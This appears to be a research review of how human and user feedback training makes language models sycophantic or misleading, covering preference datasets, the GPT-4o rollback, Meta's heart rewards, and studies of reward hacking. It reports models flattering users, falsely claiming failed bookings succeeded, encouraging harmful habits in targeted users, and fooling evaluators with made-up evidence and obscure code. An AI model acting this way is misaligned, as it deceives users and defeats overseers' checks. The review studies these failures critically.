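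It is unclear why Community Alignment differs. According to *Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which introduced the dataset, a model wrote three of the four opening responses together, with instructions to represent diverse values. Such responses may differ in values without differing in how much they agree with the user, which would produce many ties. The raters were also paid and trained, whereas Arena's voters were ordinary users. Three members of Bhattacharjee's team helped create Community Alignment, so a comparison by an outside group would be useful.

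Preferences for personal advice show a similar split between warmth and substance. *ELEPHANT* compared preferred and rejected responses to 1,404 requests for advice and found that the preferred ones contained more emotional validation and indirect language, but were no more likely to accept the user's framing of the situation.

### How a small average can matter

The 2023 and 2026 results are compatible, because training responds to the preference on each kind of prompt and not only to the average. Suppose users state a false belief in 100 prompts. On 80 of them, raters prefer a correction 55% of the time. On the other 20, perhaps about personal quarrels, they prefer agreement 70% of the time. Across all 100 prompts, raters choose agreement half the time, so the average gap is zero.

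If the starting model agrees 30% of the time on every prompt, training at β = 0.125 reduces agreement to 8% on the first 80 prompts and raises it to nearly 100% on the other 20. Average agreement falls from 30% to 26%. A developer who checked only averages would conclude that the raters were unbiased and the model had become slightly less sycophantic, and would miss that it now almost always agrees in personal quarrels. This pattern fits the finding that reward models favoured agreement on 30–40% of prompts, even though they favoured correction on most.

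Real reward models also generalise between prompts, so raters' preference for corrections on factual questions might make the model more willing to correct people in general. But as Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out, a dataset full of valid user claims could teach a model to associate agreement with reward, even when the user is wrong.

To settle the question, researchers would need to measure the average log-odds that Shapira and colleagues derive from pairs with one agreeing and one correcting answer. Each prompt would have to contain a known error, and its two answers should match in length, tone and detail. Each pair would need enough raters to estimate how they split on that prompt, instead of one average for the whole dataset. The researchers would then train otherwise identical models with and without the raters' verdicts and compare how often the models agreed with a mistaken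 user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train any model on the comparisons they graded, so their study cannot show how much sycophancy those comparisons would produce.

### Where sycophancy appears in training

Another way to test the explanation is to measure sycophancy after each stage of training. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) did this for 13 versions of open models, using multiple-choice questions. They argue that earlier studies disagreed partly because those studies counted changed answers, which depend on how firmly the model held its original answer as well as on how much the user influenced it.

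Their method separates the two. Before the user suggests anything, the model favours its own answer over the wrong one by some lead, measured in log-odds. The push is the part of that lead that the suggestion removes:

push = lead before the suggestion − lead after the suggestion

A model switches to the suggested answer only if the suggestion pushes it by at least as much as its original answer's lead. If a suggestion pushes two models by 2, the one with a lead of 1 switches and the one with a lead of 3 does not, although the suggestion influenced both equally. A finished model can therefore look more independent than its base model just because it was more certain of its original answer.

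Yao and colleagues found two kinds of sycophancy with different origins. Every base model moved towards a claim in the prompt, and moved further if the claim came from a professor than from an unreliable source. This must come from text prediction, since nobody had yet rated the models' answers. Base models largely did not give way when a user objected to an answer, but every model with later training did. If the objection named an alternative, most of these further-trained models abandoned firmly held answers about as readily as loosely held ones.

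Researchers disagree about which later training stage increases sycophancy most. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) reports that in three open model families, SmolLM3, Tülu 3 and OLMo 3, supervised fine-tuning on written examples generally caused the largest rise, and preference training added little or nothing. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that sycophancy emerged during DPO. Training the model to imitate only the chosen responses reproduced less than half of the increase, while all six methods that contrast chosen responses with rejected ones reproduced it fully. The trained model had apparently learned from the difference between the models that wrote the two sets of responses. Removing up to 60,000 suspect examples had little effect.

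These results weaken the claim that sycophancy comes mainly from preference training, but they provide less evidence about the influence of human raters. As with the loss of variety, a model that imitates another model's answers may pick up the preferences of that model's raters, and people did not judge all the comparisons used in DPO.

### Warmth without raters

Raters may also encourage sycophancy indirectly, by rewarding another trait that makes a model agree with users more. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher tested one such trait, warmth, in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (*Nature*, 2026). They took 3,667 chatbot responses from real conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite them in a warmer tone without changing the content. They then trained five models, including GPT-4o itself, to imitate the rewritten responses, without having raters compare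 any answers.

The warmer models made more mistakes on questions about general knowledge, common falsehoods, medicine and conspiracy theories, with an error rate 7.4 percentage points higher on average. The difference rose to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness and to 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief. Roughly 4 of those 11 points came from the user's belief. The rest was a general loss of accuracy, since the models made more errors even when the user stated no belief.

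Fine-tuning itself does not seem to be the cause. Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style, and these did about as well as the original models or better. Shorter answers explained little of the difference, and the warm models mostly kept their scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics. However, the cold and warm rewrites may have differed in more than warmth, and the researchers checked only 50 of the warm rewrites against the original text.

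Ibrahim and colleagues suggest two explanations for the link between warmth and agreement. People often soften the truth to be kind, so the models may have learned from human writing that warmth and agreement go together. Or raters may have rewarded warmth over correctness when developers first trained these models. Both could be true. If the first is true, rewarding only a kind tone could still make a model agree with more false beliefs. This is a realistic worry because preferred advice contains more emotional validation. Ibrahim and colleagues also point to OpenAI's 2025 personality update to GPT-4o, which the company reversed over concerns about sycophancy.

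### Grading instructions and user profiles

An LLM judge can favour sycophantic answers, as human raters can, if its instructions reward agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues selected 20 values, such as empathy and supportiveness, that seemed likely to cause this. They asked Claude Opus, without mentioning sycophancy, to write a rubric for each value. The rubric for social harmony included an instruction to reward responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

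The researchers then trained copies of a small Llama model, some to score well on each rubric and others to score well on a rubric that prioritised the opposite of each value. After 1,000 steps, the first group agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of tests and the second in 36.9%. A neutral rubric gave 37.9%, so emphasising the values added only about 2 points. But the difference between the two groups had grown throughout training, from 0.3 points after ten steps to 2.95 at the end, and might have kept growing.

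This shows that an LLM judge can pass on a preference for agreement that nobody intended. It doesn't show how often this happens, because the researchers chose values they expected to cause trouble. When they tried 20 random values, some increased sycophancy and others reduced it.

The same team found a larger effect without any training. They gave 14 models messages in which agreement would usually be a mistake, with and without a paragraph describing the user. A profile that matched the user raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini. Someone else's profile made little difference, so the models were responding to the match with the user, not just to the extra text. When a long conversation about science and mathematics came between the profile and the message, the rate was only 2.4 points above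 the baseline.

The profiles and messages were synthetic, and the researchers designed the messages to suit the profiles, so the effect is probably smaller in ordinary use. None of the messages contained a fully valid claim, so a model that disagreed with everyone would have done well. Still, the result shows that a developer who tests a model without user profiles may underestimate how sycophantic it will be when it has a memory of the user.

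### Having someone else rate the answers

One possible remedy is to stop people from rating answers to their own prompts. Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters may favour agreement because they find it kinder to the user or because they share the user's false belief. The second reason should be strongest when people rate answers to their own prompts, which often state their beliefs.

Suppose one person in five believes that muscle turns into fat, and raters choose between an answer that agrees with this belief and one that corrects it. Believers choose the agreeing answer 90% of the time, and everyone else chooses it 30% of the time. If users who state the belief rate the answers they receive, the agreeing answer wins 90% of the time. If randomly chosen strangers rate the same answers, it wins only 42% of the time, so training favours the correction.

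People may prefer agreement more when they rate answers to their own prompts, but this is still a conjecture, and the existing evidence is unclear. Arena users, who rated answers to their own prompts, had by far the largest preference for agreement on invalid moral and interpersonal claims. But Community Alignment raters also wrote many of their own prompts and showed almost no preference for agreement overall. Sharma and colleagues' crowd workers had not written the prompts but still sometimes chose the agreeing answer on difficult misconceptions. A proper test would show the same pairs of answers to the author of each prompt and to strangers, then compare their choices.

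Independent rating also has drawbacks. A stranger may be a better judge than the user of whether the user is right about a quarrel, but a worse judge of what the user wanted from a poem or a letter. Strangers who hold a common misconception will not correct it, and a kind stranger may still choose the gentler answer. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a related method that uses a model to simulate different stakeholders and builds the training comparisons from their preferences.

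### Penalising agreement

Another remedy leaves the raters alone and changes the reward. Let A be 1 if a response agrees with the user's false belief and 0 if it doesn't. Shapira and colleagues propose training on this corrected reward:

corrected reward = r − λ · A

To choose λ, let m₁ be the average weight, exp(r/β), of the starting model's agreeing responses, and let m₀ be the average weight of its other responses. Ordinary training multiplies the ratio of agreeing to other responses by m₁/m₀. The penalty multiplies the weight of every agreeing response by exp(−λ/β), so the two effects cancel when:

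λ = β · log(m₁/m₀)

If m₁ is smaller than m₀, training already reduces agreement and λ is zero. Shapira and colleagues prove that this correction is the smallest possible. Of all the policies that agree with the user no more often than the starting model, it produces the one closest in KL divergence to the result of ordinary training.

In the muscle example, the agreeing answer scores 0.5 higher than the correction, so a penalty λ of 0.5 keeps the model agreeing 30% of the time at any β. If scores vary within each group, the penalty has to change with β. Suppose half the agreeing answers score 1, half score 0, and every correction scores 0.6. The penalty is then 0.02 at β = 1 but 0.31 at β = 0.125, because optimisation is stronger at lower β and shifts the model towards the highest-scoring agreeing answers.

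The penalty prevents training from increasing sycophancy, but it doesn't remove what was already there. A model that agreed with the muscle myth 30% of the time before RLHF will still do so afterwards. This limits the penalty's usefulness if much of the sycophancy comes from text prediction and supervised fine-tuning. Calculating a separate λ for every prompt would take too much computation, so Shapira and colleagues suggest a single value that prevents an increase on average. Agreement could still rise on some prompts as long as it fell on others.

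A more serious difficulty is that the developer needs a reliable detector of agreement. A response can endorse a belief by leaving out the evidence against it, and mild endorsement is often hard to tell from neutrality. Suppose the detector misses one in ten agreeing answers to the muscle question, and these score as well as the other agreeing answers. At β = 0.125, training multiplies the missed answers' relative weight by 55, and total agreement rises from 30% to 73%. This is better than the 96% without a penalty, but the policy has mostly learned to agree in ways the detector misses.

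The developer also has to know when the user is wrong, since the penalty should apply only to agreement with false beliefs. An LLM judge can check for common misconceptions, but on harder questions it may make the same mistake as the user. Shapira and colleagues did not test their penalty in training, but they cite a 2024 study by Papadatos and Freedman, who reduced sycophancy in best-of-N selection by subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward.

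If training also penalizes agreement with users who are right, the model may become stubborn. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) warns that training against sycophancy can make a model worse at revising its answers when it should. The paper describes one set of training comparisons for resisting mere pressure, another for updating rationally, and a joint set that combines them.

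## Feedback from users of deployed products

Once a chatbot is in use, its developer can collect feedback from users as well as from paid raters. Users click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, choose between two responses shown side by side, or come back the next day. This feedback costs the developer very little and covers the questions people actually ask. But users judge answers to their own questions, without instructions, and usually before they know how the advice will turn out.

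### What a user's reaction records

A user's thumbs-up concerns a single response, so it can also reflect the user's mood, the topic or how the conversation had gone. When a paid rater compares two responses to the same prompt, anything unusual about the prompt affects both. Most responses in a deployed product also get no reaction from users. Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta report in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) that users of the company's chatbot gave a "Love" heart to about 0.1% of its messages. Messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. People often say goodbye after a conversation that went well, so the heart may have been for the conversation rather than the farewell, and a reward model trained to predict hearts cannot easily separate the two.

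Developers also learn from what users do. In an A/B test, a developer randomly gives some users a new version of the model and others the old one, then compares the two groups' reactions and how much they use the product. Because the assignment is random, a large enough difference between the groups can be attributed to the new version, but the test does not show whether that difference is good for users.

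### The case for user feedback

A product is meant to serve its users, and they know what they wanted from a request. Han and colleagues argue that paid raters follow researchers' guidelines, which may not match users' priorities. Users also ask questions that raters never judge, such as the medical requests that NVIDIA's raters had to skip. Complaints seem especially useful because, as OpenAI puts it, a thumbs-down "usually means something went wrong".

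Programming provides some of the better evidence. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how Cursor, which makes a programming tool, trains its model on users' responses and can release a new version every five hours. Developers usually train such models in simulated coding environments, but users are much harder to simulate than computers. In an A/B test, the rate at which the model's edits stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. These gains are small and reported without margins of error. Still, whether users keep an edit is probably a better sign of quality than a click, because they have had some chance to run the code.

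The model also found ways to exploit the reward. Cursor at first discarded examples in which the model had issued an invalid command, so the model learned to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because the reward did not penalise it for code it hadn't written. Cursor fixed both problems by changing how it calculated the reward. Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make reward hacking easier to catch, since people trying to get work done are less forgiving than a benchmark. This is plausible when code doesn't run, but less so when the user believes a false answer.

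### Training for hearts

Han and colleagues measured what happens as a developer gives user approval more weight. They used hearts as the sign of approval, partly because hearts predicted whether new users would stay. When the share of a user's first-day messages with a heart was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. This is only a correlation, and people who already like a product may both give more hearts and stay longer.

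The researchers trained a reward model on a million messages to predict hearts. Across ten versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score correlated at 0.95 with the rate of hearts from real users. They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with the same reward weights for helpfulness (0.7) and safety (0.3) but different weights for predicted hearts. Each version answered at least a million prompts from users.

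| Weight on hearts | Change in rate of hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

In absolute terms, the largest increase was from about 0.1% of messages to 0.128%. The smaller gain is uncertain, with a confidence interval from 0.7% to 18.7%. This interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats prompts as independent and some users must have sent many.

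The messages became more cheerful without becoming longer. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Both versions trained for hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline, and the one that gave hearts the most weight sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to a user who was typing gibberish. The reward model was poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones, and it sometimes penalised the chatbot for correctly refusing requests.

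The helpfulness score came from a reward model trained on paid raters' comparisons, so its fall shows that users and paid raters reward different things. It does not by itself show that the users were wrong. The repeated goodbyes are a clearer failure, since they ended conversations that users were trying to continue. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding predicted hearts only when the helpfulness score is also high, but they did not test this.

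### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. By Sunday 27 April the company knew something was wrong. It changed the model's system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, described the withdrawn model's responses as "overly supportive but disingenuous" and said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. In a fuller account on 2 May, OpenAI added that the model had validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

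The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

A small calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose the primary reward scores a correction 0.5 above an agreeing answer, the thumbs reward scores the agreeing answer 1 point higher, and the developer trains on a weighted average of the two. The starting model agrees 30% of the time and β is 0.125. Training on the primary reward alone reduces agreement to 1%. Giving the thumbs reward 20% of the weight results in 8% agreement, so the model is still much less sycophantic than before training. With 40% of the weight, agreement rises to 49%, and with 50% it rises to 76%. OpenAI has not published the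 reward weights it used, so these numbers only illustrate how giving a useful signal a little more weight can make it harmful.

OpenAI's tests before the launch did not reveal the model's sycophancy. Its offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. None of the evaluations used to decide launches measured sycophancy. Expert testers did not explicitly report it either, although some were concerned about the model's tone and some said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched the model despite these concerns because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

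OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each change "may have played a part", and it said that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly. OpenAI did not publish a test of the update without the thumbs reward, so we cannot tell from its accounts how much of the sycophancy came from that reward. The accounts do show that a favourable A/B test is weak evidence against sycophancy, because users may like being flattered.

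OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a launch even when A/B tests look good, and to add sycophancy tests to its release process. It also planned to give long-term satisfaction more weight in the feedback it used, which would require a way to measure it. *The New York Times* later interviewed more than 40 current and former employees. According to its report, quoted in Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had raised concerns about the model but lost the argument when A/B tests showed that users kept coming back. In a passage reprinted in Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, an OpenAI spokesperson said that the company watches whether users return because this shows that ChatGPT is useful. Return visits cover a longer period than a click, but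 a person may also return because the chatbot takes their side or because they have come to depend on it.

### Approval before the consequences

Users often rate advice before they have acted on it. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for the effects of this in more than 500,000 conversations with Anthropic's Claude that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. A classifier flagged conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, and those in which the assistant made moral judgements or personal decisions for the user. All three kinds had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the average conversation.

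Some conversations also contained signs that the harm had already happened. Users who had apparently adopted a false belief still gave more approval than average, but those who had acted on the assistant's words or judgements against their own values, often with signs of regret, gave much less. Some of the regretful users in the wider study had sent a message the assistant had written for them and then felt that "it wasn't me". The low approval fits the idea that users mark down a harm they have noticed, and it is one reason to collect ratings after the outcome is known. However, the ratings covered whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different response. Even the most common kind of severe case appeared in fewer than one in a thousand ordinary conversations.

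The same study suggests that a broader reward can weaken this preference. The researchers took a reward model that Anthropic had trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and used it to pick the best of up to 32 responses to each of 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering responses. Choosing from more responses did little to change the share of picks that were disempowering. The reward model therefore did not discourage such responses, though it also did not favour them as users' ratings would suggest.

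### What agreement does to the person who gets it

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested experimentally how a model's agreement affects users. They first compared 11 models, including GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, with human advisers. An LLM judge marked whether each response explicitly endorsed or rejected what the user had done or planned to do.

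On general requests for advice, human advisers endorsed the user's action 39% of the time. The models did so 48% more often, though it is unclear whether this is a relative increase or a difference in percentage points. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong in a dispute. The forum had ruled against all of these posters, but the models endorsed their actions 51% of the time. When given statements describing harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature, the models endorsed the act 47% of the time.

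These rates exclude responses that took no clear side. The median model apparently took a side on only 1,432 of the 6,560 harmful statements, so a rate of 47% may mean that it endorsed about a tenth of the full set. The human rate on the Reddit posts was zero only because the researchers selected posts with that verdict. In a letter to *Science*, quoted in Simanaitis's *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (2026), Shaoshuai Meng objected that online comments may not reflect ordinary social life, in which people flatter each other too. Cheng and colleagues replied in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI* that they had chosen judges with no stake in the dispute because people often see AI as a neutral source. They also reported that the result held when they used crowd workers' judgements instead.

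The experiments on people are more informative about user feedback. In two of them, 1,605 participants imagined being in a dispute where Reddit users had ruled against them, and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model over eight turns. The table gives the estimated effect of the agreeable version compared with the critical one, on scales from 1 to 7.

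| Experiment | Feeling in the right | Willingness to make amends | Rated quality of the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or neutral tone | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.64 |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled human or AI | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.90 |
| Real dispute, live chat | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.46 |

Participants also trusted the agreeable version more and were about 13% more willing to use it again. Neither the warmth of the reply nor the label significantly changed how far people felt they were in the right or wanted to make amends. This suggests that the endorsement mattered and that a friendly tone alone would not have had the same effect.

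The study had no neutral condition, because participants often read neutral replies as agreement. The critical reply may therefore have caused part of the difference by making people more apologetic. In the live chats, nobody established who had been in the wrong, so the agreeable model may sometimes have been right. The study also measured people's intentions straight after the exchange, not what they did later.

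For training, the preference matters as much as the harm. Each participant rated only one version, but the spread of ratings implied by the live-chat results suggests that a random rating of the agreeable model would be higher than one of the critical model about 59% of the time. If users chose between responses by the same modest margin, training at β = 0.125 would raise a model's rate of agreement from 30% to 89%.

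### Learning which users to mislead

Williams, Carroll and colleagues studied a more extreme possibility in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They started from a small Llama model that already had safety training and behaved well in almost all their tests. Other language models played the users and rated its responses from 1 to 10. In each round, the researchers treated the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down. They trained the model with Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), which learns from unpaired good and bad examples. The updated model held new conversations, and the cycle continued until the ratings stopped rising.

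The researchers built four settings in which a harmful response could earn a high rating:

- In a therapy chat, users wanted encouragement for a harmful habit, and the model learned to give it. When a pharmacist with a gambling problem considered taking medication from work to sell, it called her plan clever and advised her to watch the inventory so that nobody would notice.
- When users asked for a booking, the booking tool always failed, but they couldn't see the error. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to question whether the trip was a good idea.
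- Some users were unsure whether to try something risky, such as smoking. Those who went ahead enjoyed it and gave higher ratings later in the conversation. The model learned to leave out the risks.
- On political questions, the model learned to agree strongly with the user, however extreme the view.

These behaviours appeared within a few rounds. Similar ones emerged in Gemma models with up to 27 billion parameters.

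Most people would probably not reward a therapist for encouraging theft, so the researchers changed the therapy setting so that only some users did. Even when these were 2% of users, the model learned to encourage them while giving everyone else sound advice. They were easy to identify because their profiles described them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. In a further test, half the users rewarded harmful encouragement, and their profiles differed from the others only in favourite colour. The model learned to use the colour instead. When the opening messages were identical, it relied on the rest of the conversation and made more mistakes, acting harmfully with 75% of the users who rewarded harmful encouragement and 20% of the others.

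Training finds this strategy because it raises the average rating, and a developer might miss it because the rise is small. Suppose 2% of users rate harmful encouragement 8 and good advice 4, while everyone else rates good advice 8 and harmful encouragement 4. A model that always gives good advice averages 7.92, and one that encourages only the 2% averages 8.00. That is a rise of about 1%, which would appear as an improvement in an A/B test.

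Williams and colleagues mixed examples from existing safety datasets into the training data, but this did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when these examples made up 75% of the data. They also tried having GPT-4o mini remove conversations it classified as harmful before each round of training. This often helped, but no version of the filter worked best in every setting. In the booking setting, the model trained on filtered conversations stopped falsely claiming success and instead talked users out of booking, which the filter was worse at recognising.

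Scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often did not change after training, and did not change at all when only 2% of users rewarded harm. Adding safety data could even improve the scores without fixing the behaviour. When the researchers let a trained model reason privately before answering, it almost always justified its harmful advice as good for the user. Written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer, so this is weak evidence of intent, but it suggests that asking the model to think first would not have prevented the harm.

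Williams and colleagues acknowledge that they ran no experiments with real users, which would have been expensive and possibly unethical. Simulated users cannot show how often any of this would happen in a real product. The researchers chose settings where they expected trouble, and deliberately made some of them unrealistic. Real users would eventually discover that they had no hotel room, and might complain. They also rate few messages, whereas the simulated users rated every conversation, so a real developer would have much less data on any small group. The 2% result comes from the therapy setting alone. The experiments show that training can produce targeted harm if a small group of users rewards it, but not how large such groups are.

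They also point out an advantage of paid raters. A model usually has no information about the person who will rate its response, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general, whereas a chatbot with access to a user's history can learn tricks that work on people like that user.

### Competing for votes

Developers compete for user approval on public leaderboards such as Arena, where a visitor enters a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for one. Arena calculates each model's score from these votes using a version of the Bradley–Terry formula. Because the votes come from many people asking their own questions, they are a useful check on a company's own evaluations. But a high rank is good publicity, so developers have a reason to train for voters' tastes, including unhelpful ones. In the Arena votes that Bhattacharjee and colleagues graded, the more agreeable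 response won more often than it lost when users were wrong about a moral or personal matter.

In April 2025, Meta advertised the Arena score of an experimental version of its Llama 4 Maverick model that it had tuned for conversation, but it released a different version to the public. A developer can also gain from luck by testing several versions privately and publishing only the best result. If ten versions are equally good and chance moves each score by about 10 points, the highest will be about 15 points too high on average.

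## Wrong answers that persuade

Training a model on human approval can raise its ratings by making its answers more accurate or by making its mistakes harder to notice. In the second case, readers would be worse off because they would catch fewer errors when checking the model's work.

### How approval can rise on its own

Suppose a model writes 100 programs, 40 of them correct. Raters accept 30 of the correct programs and 18 of the 60 wrong ones, so their approval rate is 48% and their false positive rate, the share of wrong programs they accept, is 30%. After training, the model still writes 40 correct programs and raters still accept 30 of them, but they now accept 29 of the wrong ones. The false positive rate has risen to 48% and the approval rate to 59%.

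The model writes no more correct programs than it did before, but a developer who saw only the approval rates and assumed that raters' accuracy had not changed would conclude that it now wrote about 64. The share of accepted programs that are wrong has risen from 38% to 49%.

### Testing for it with real evaluators

Wen and colleagues looked for this pattern in two tasks with known right answers. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset, and wrote an argument for its choice. Each question was about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens, and the wrong option was the one that had attracted the most votes from earlier readers. In the other, a model wrote a Python program to solve a problem from APPS, a collection of algorithmic programming challenges.

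The researchers used models with 7 billion parameters, Llama 2 for the questions and DeepSeek-Coder for the programs. They first trained each model to imitate good answers, then trained it with reinforcement learning. For the questions, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar answers and arguments in an earlier study of debate, and the other on votes from Arena.

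The researchers had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they wrote a rule to imitate human evaluators. In a pilot study, evaluators had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests. The rule therefore gave a program a reward of 1 if it passed the two easiest tests in its suite, and 0 otherwise.

People then judged the outputs from before and after reinforcement learning, without knowing which model had written them. The researchers hired 35 native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, to judge the answers to the questions. These judges had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. The researchers also hired 10 students of computer science or electronic engineering to judge the programs. These students had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Judges in both groups earned more money for correct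 verdicts. Each group judged each model's answers to 250 questions or problems.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, earlier human judgements | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

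The models' correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. With the first reward, evaluators ended up wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance. They probably also rejected more correct answers. If about half the answers were wrong, a 24-point rise in the false positive rate would by itself raise approval by 12 points, but approval rose by only 6. This estimate is rough because the false positive rates cover only questions that both versions of the model got wrong.

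Carelessness does not seem to explain the results. People evaluating programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's work (558 seconds on average, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests for it. The effect also did not come from a few gullible people, since the error rate rose for 71% and 76% of evaluators under the two rewards used for question answering, and for 90% of those judging programs.

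### What changed in the outputs

Before reinforcement learning, the model's arguments for wrong answers often had obvious flaws. In one, the model began by defending one option and ended by defending the other. After training, it stuck to one option and supported it with selective quotations or convincing made-up evidence. In one case, the model backed a wrong answer about open-access journals with made-up statistics, and the evaluator cited them as a reason for agreeing.

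After training, the programs became harder to read. The wrong ones had fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow, so evaluators could not easily follow the logic and relied on running tests. They also contained fewer of the mistakes that evaluators looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list. Wrong programs from the original model typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote, while those from the trained model could pass all three to five tests the evaluator wrote. In one pair, the trained model's program passed 27% of the full test suite, compared with 58% for the original model's, but it was the only one of the two to pass every test the evaluator tried.

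Wen and colleagues point out that developers who spot-check a few outputs could be fooled in the same way. This makes the problem harder to notice than padding or a servile tone, which a developer can see by reading a few responses.

### How far the numbers can be trusted

To find out whether the imperfect rewards were responsible, Wen and colleagues also trained models with correctness itself as the reward and had people judge the answers to a subset of 160 questions. These models became more accurate, and the false positive rate rose much less than it had with the imperfect rewards. On the reading questions, evaluators often found the arguments unconvincing and said they were unsure, because the training had not rewarded good explanations. The comparison is fairly good evidence that whether reinforcement learning makes errors persuasive depends on what it rewards.

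The programming result depends on how well a rule based on two easy tests stands in for a rater. The rule's verdicts correlated with the evaluators' verdicts at 0.59, compared with 0.63 between one evaluator and another and 0.49 for the full test suite. So the rule predicted an evaluator's verdict almost as well as a second evaluator would have. But the rule and the evaluators may not have accepted the same wrong programs, and a reward model trained on real verdicts might also have penalised tangled code, which the rule ignored. Still, the model had trained on two easy tests per problem, and its wrong programs also passed new tests that people wrote themselves. With only ten evaluators, the rise in their error rate was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049).

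The time limit matters more for the questions, because the evaluators had three minutes and most people would need about fifteen to read one of the passages. Even before reinforcement learning, the evaluators were wrong more than 40% of the time, which is not much better than guessing. The result may therefore apply to hurried raters of long documents but not to raters who have time to check. Wen and colleagues say that they did not study more or less capable evaluators, and that evaluators might be harder to fool if they gave more detailed feedback than a verdict of right or wrong.

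### A failed replication

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) accept that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead people, but doubt that the original study shows how strong the effect is in ordinary training. They had planned to build on that study and began by rerunning its code.

In the question task, the code cut each passage to its first 482 tokens, less than a tenth of the average length. When Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o check the shortened passages, it judged that 86–89% lacked the information needed to answer the questions. The reward models received none of the passage. The model being trained could therefore do little more than guess and argue well for its guess, and the reward model could score only how good the argument sounded. In the reruns, the trained models chose the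 same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full passage, which required Llama 3.1, a newer model that can handle longer texts. They also had it reason before choosing an answer and changed the reward model's instructions. With these changes, reinforcement learning on the general reward raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original study it had stayed at about 50%. When they kept the new model and instructions but removed most of the passage again, accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the improvement came from giving the models the full passage.

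The new result shows that a reward learned from general human preferences can make a model much more accurate on this task. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluation, so the result does not show whether the remaining errors became easier or harder to spot. If 28 answers in 100 are still wrong, people might accept 10 of them as correct, or 20.

They did not rerun the training for the programming task either. The training code for that task cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the model to write dense code. But Chandna and colleagues say they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the programming result.

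Wen and colleagues replied in the forum version of the critique that the flaws in the rewards were part of the design, and that they never prompted the model to deceive or explicitly rewarded it for deceiving. They withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate a person with no time to check a long document. They add that popular training software commonly shortens inputs, and that companies with less computing power than the largest developers may have to do the same.

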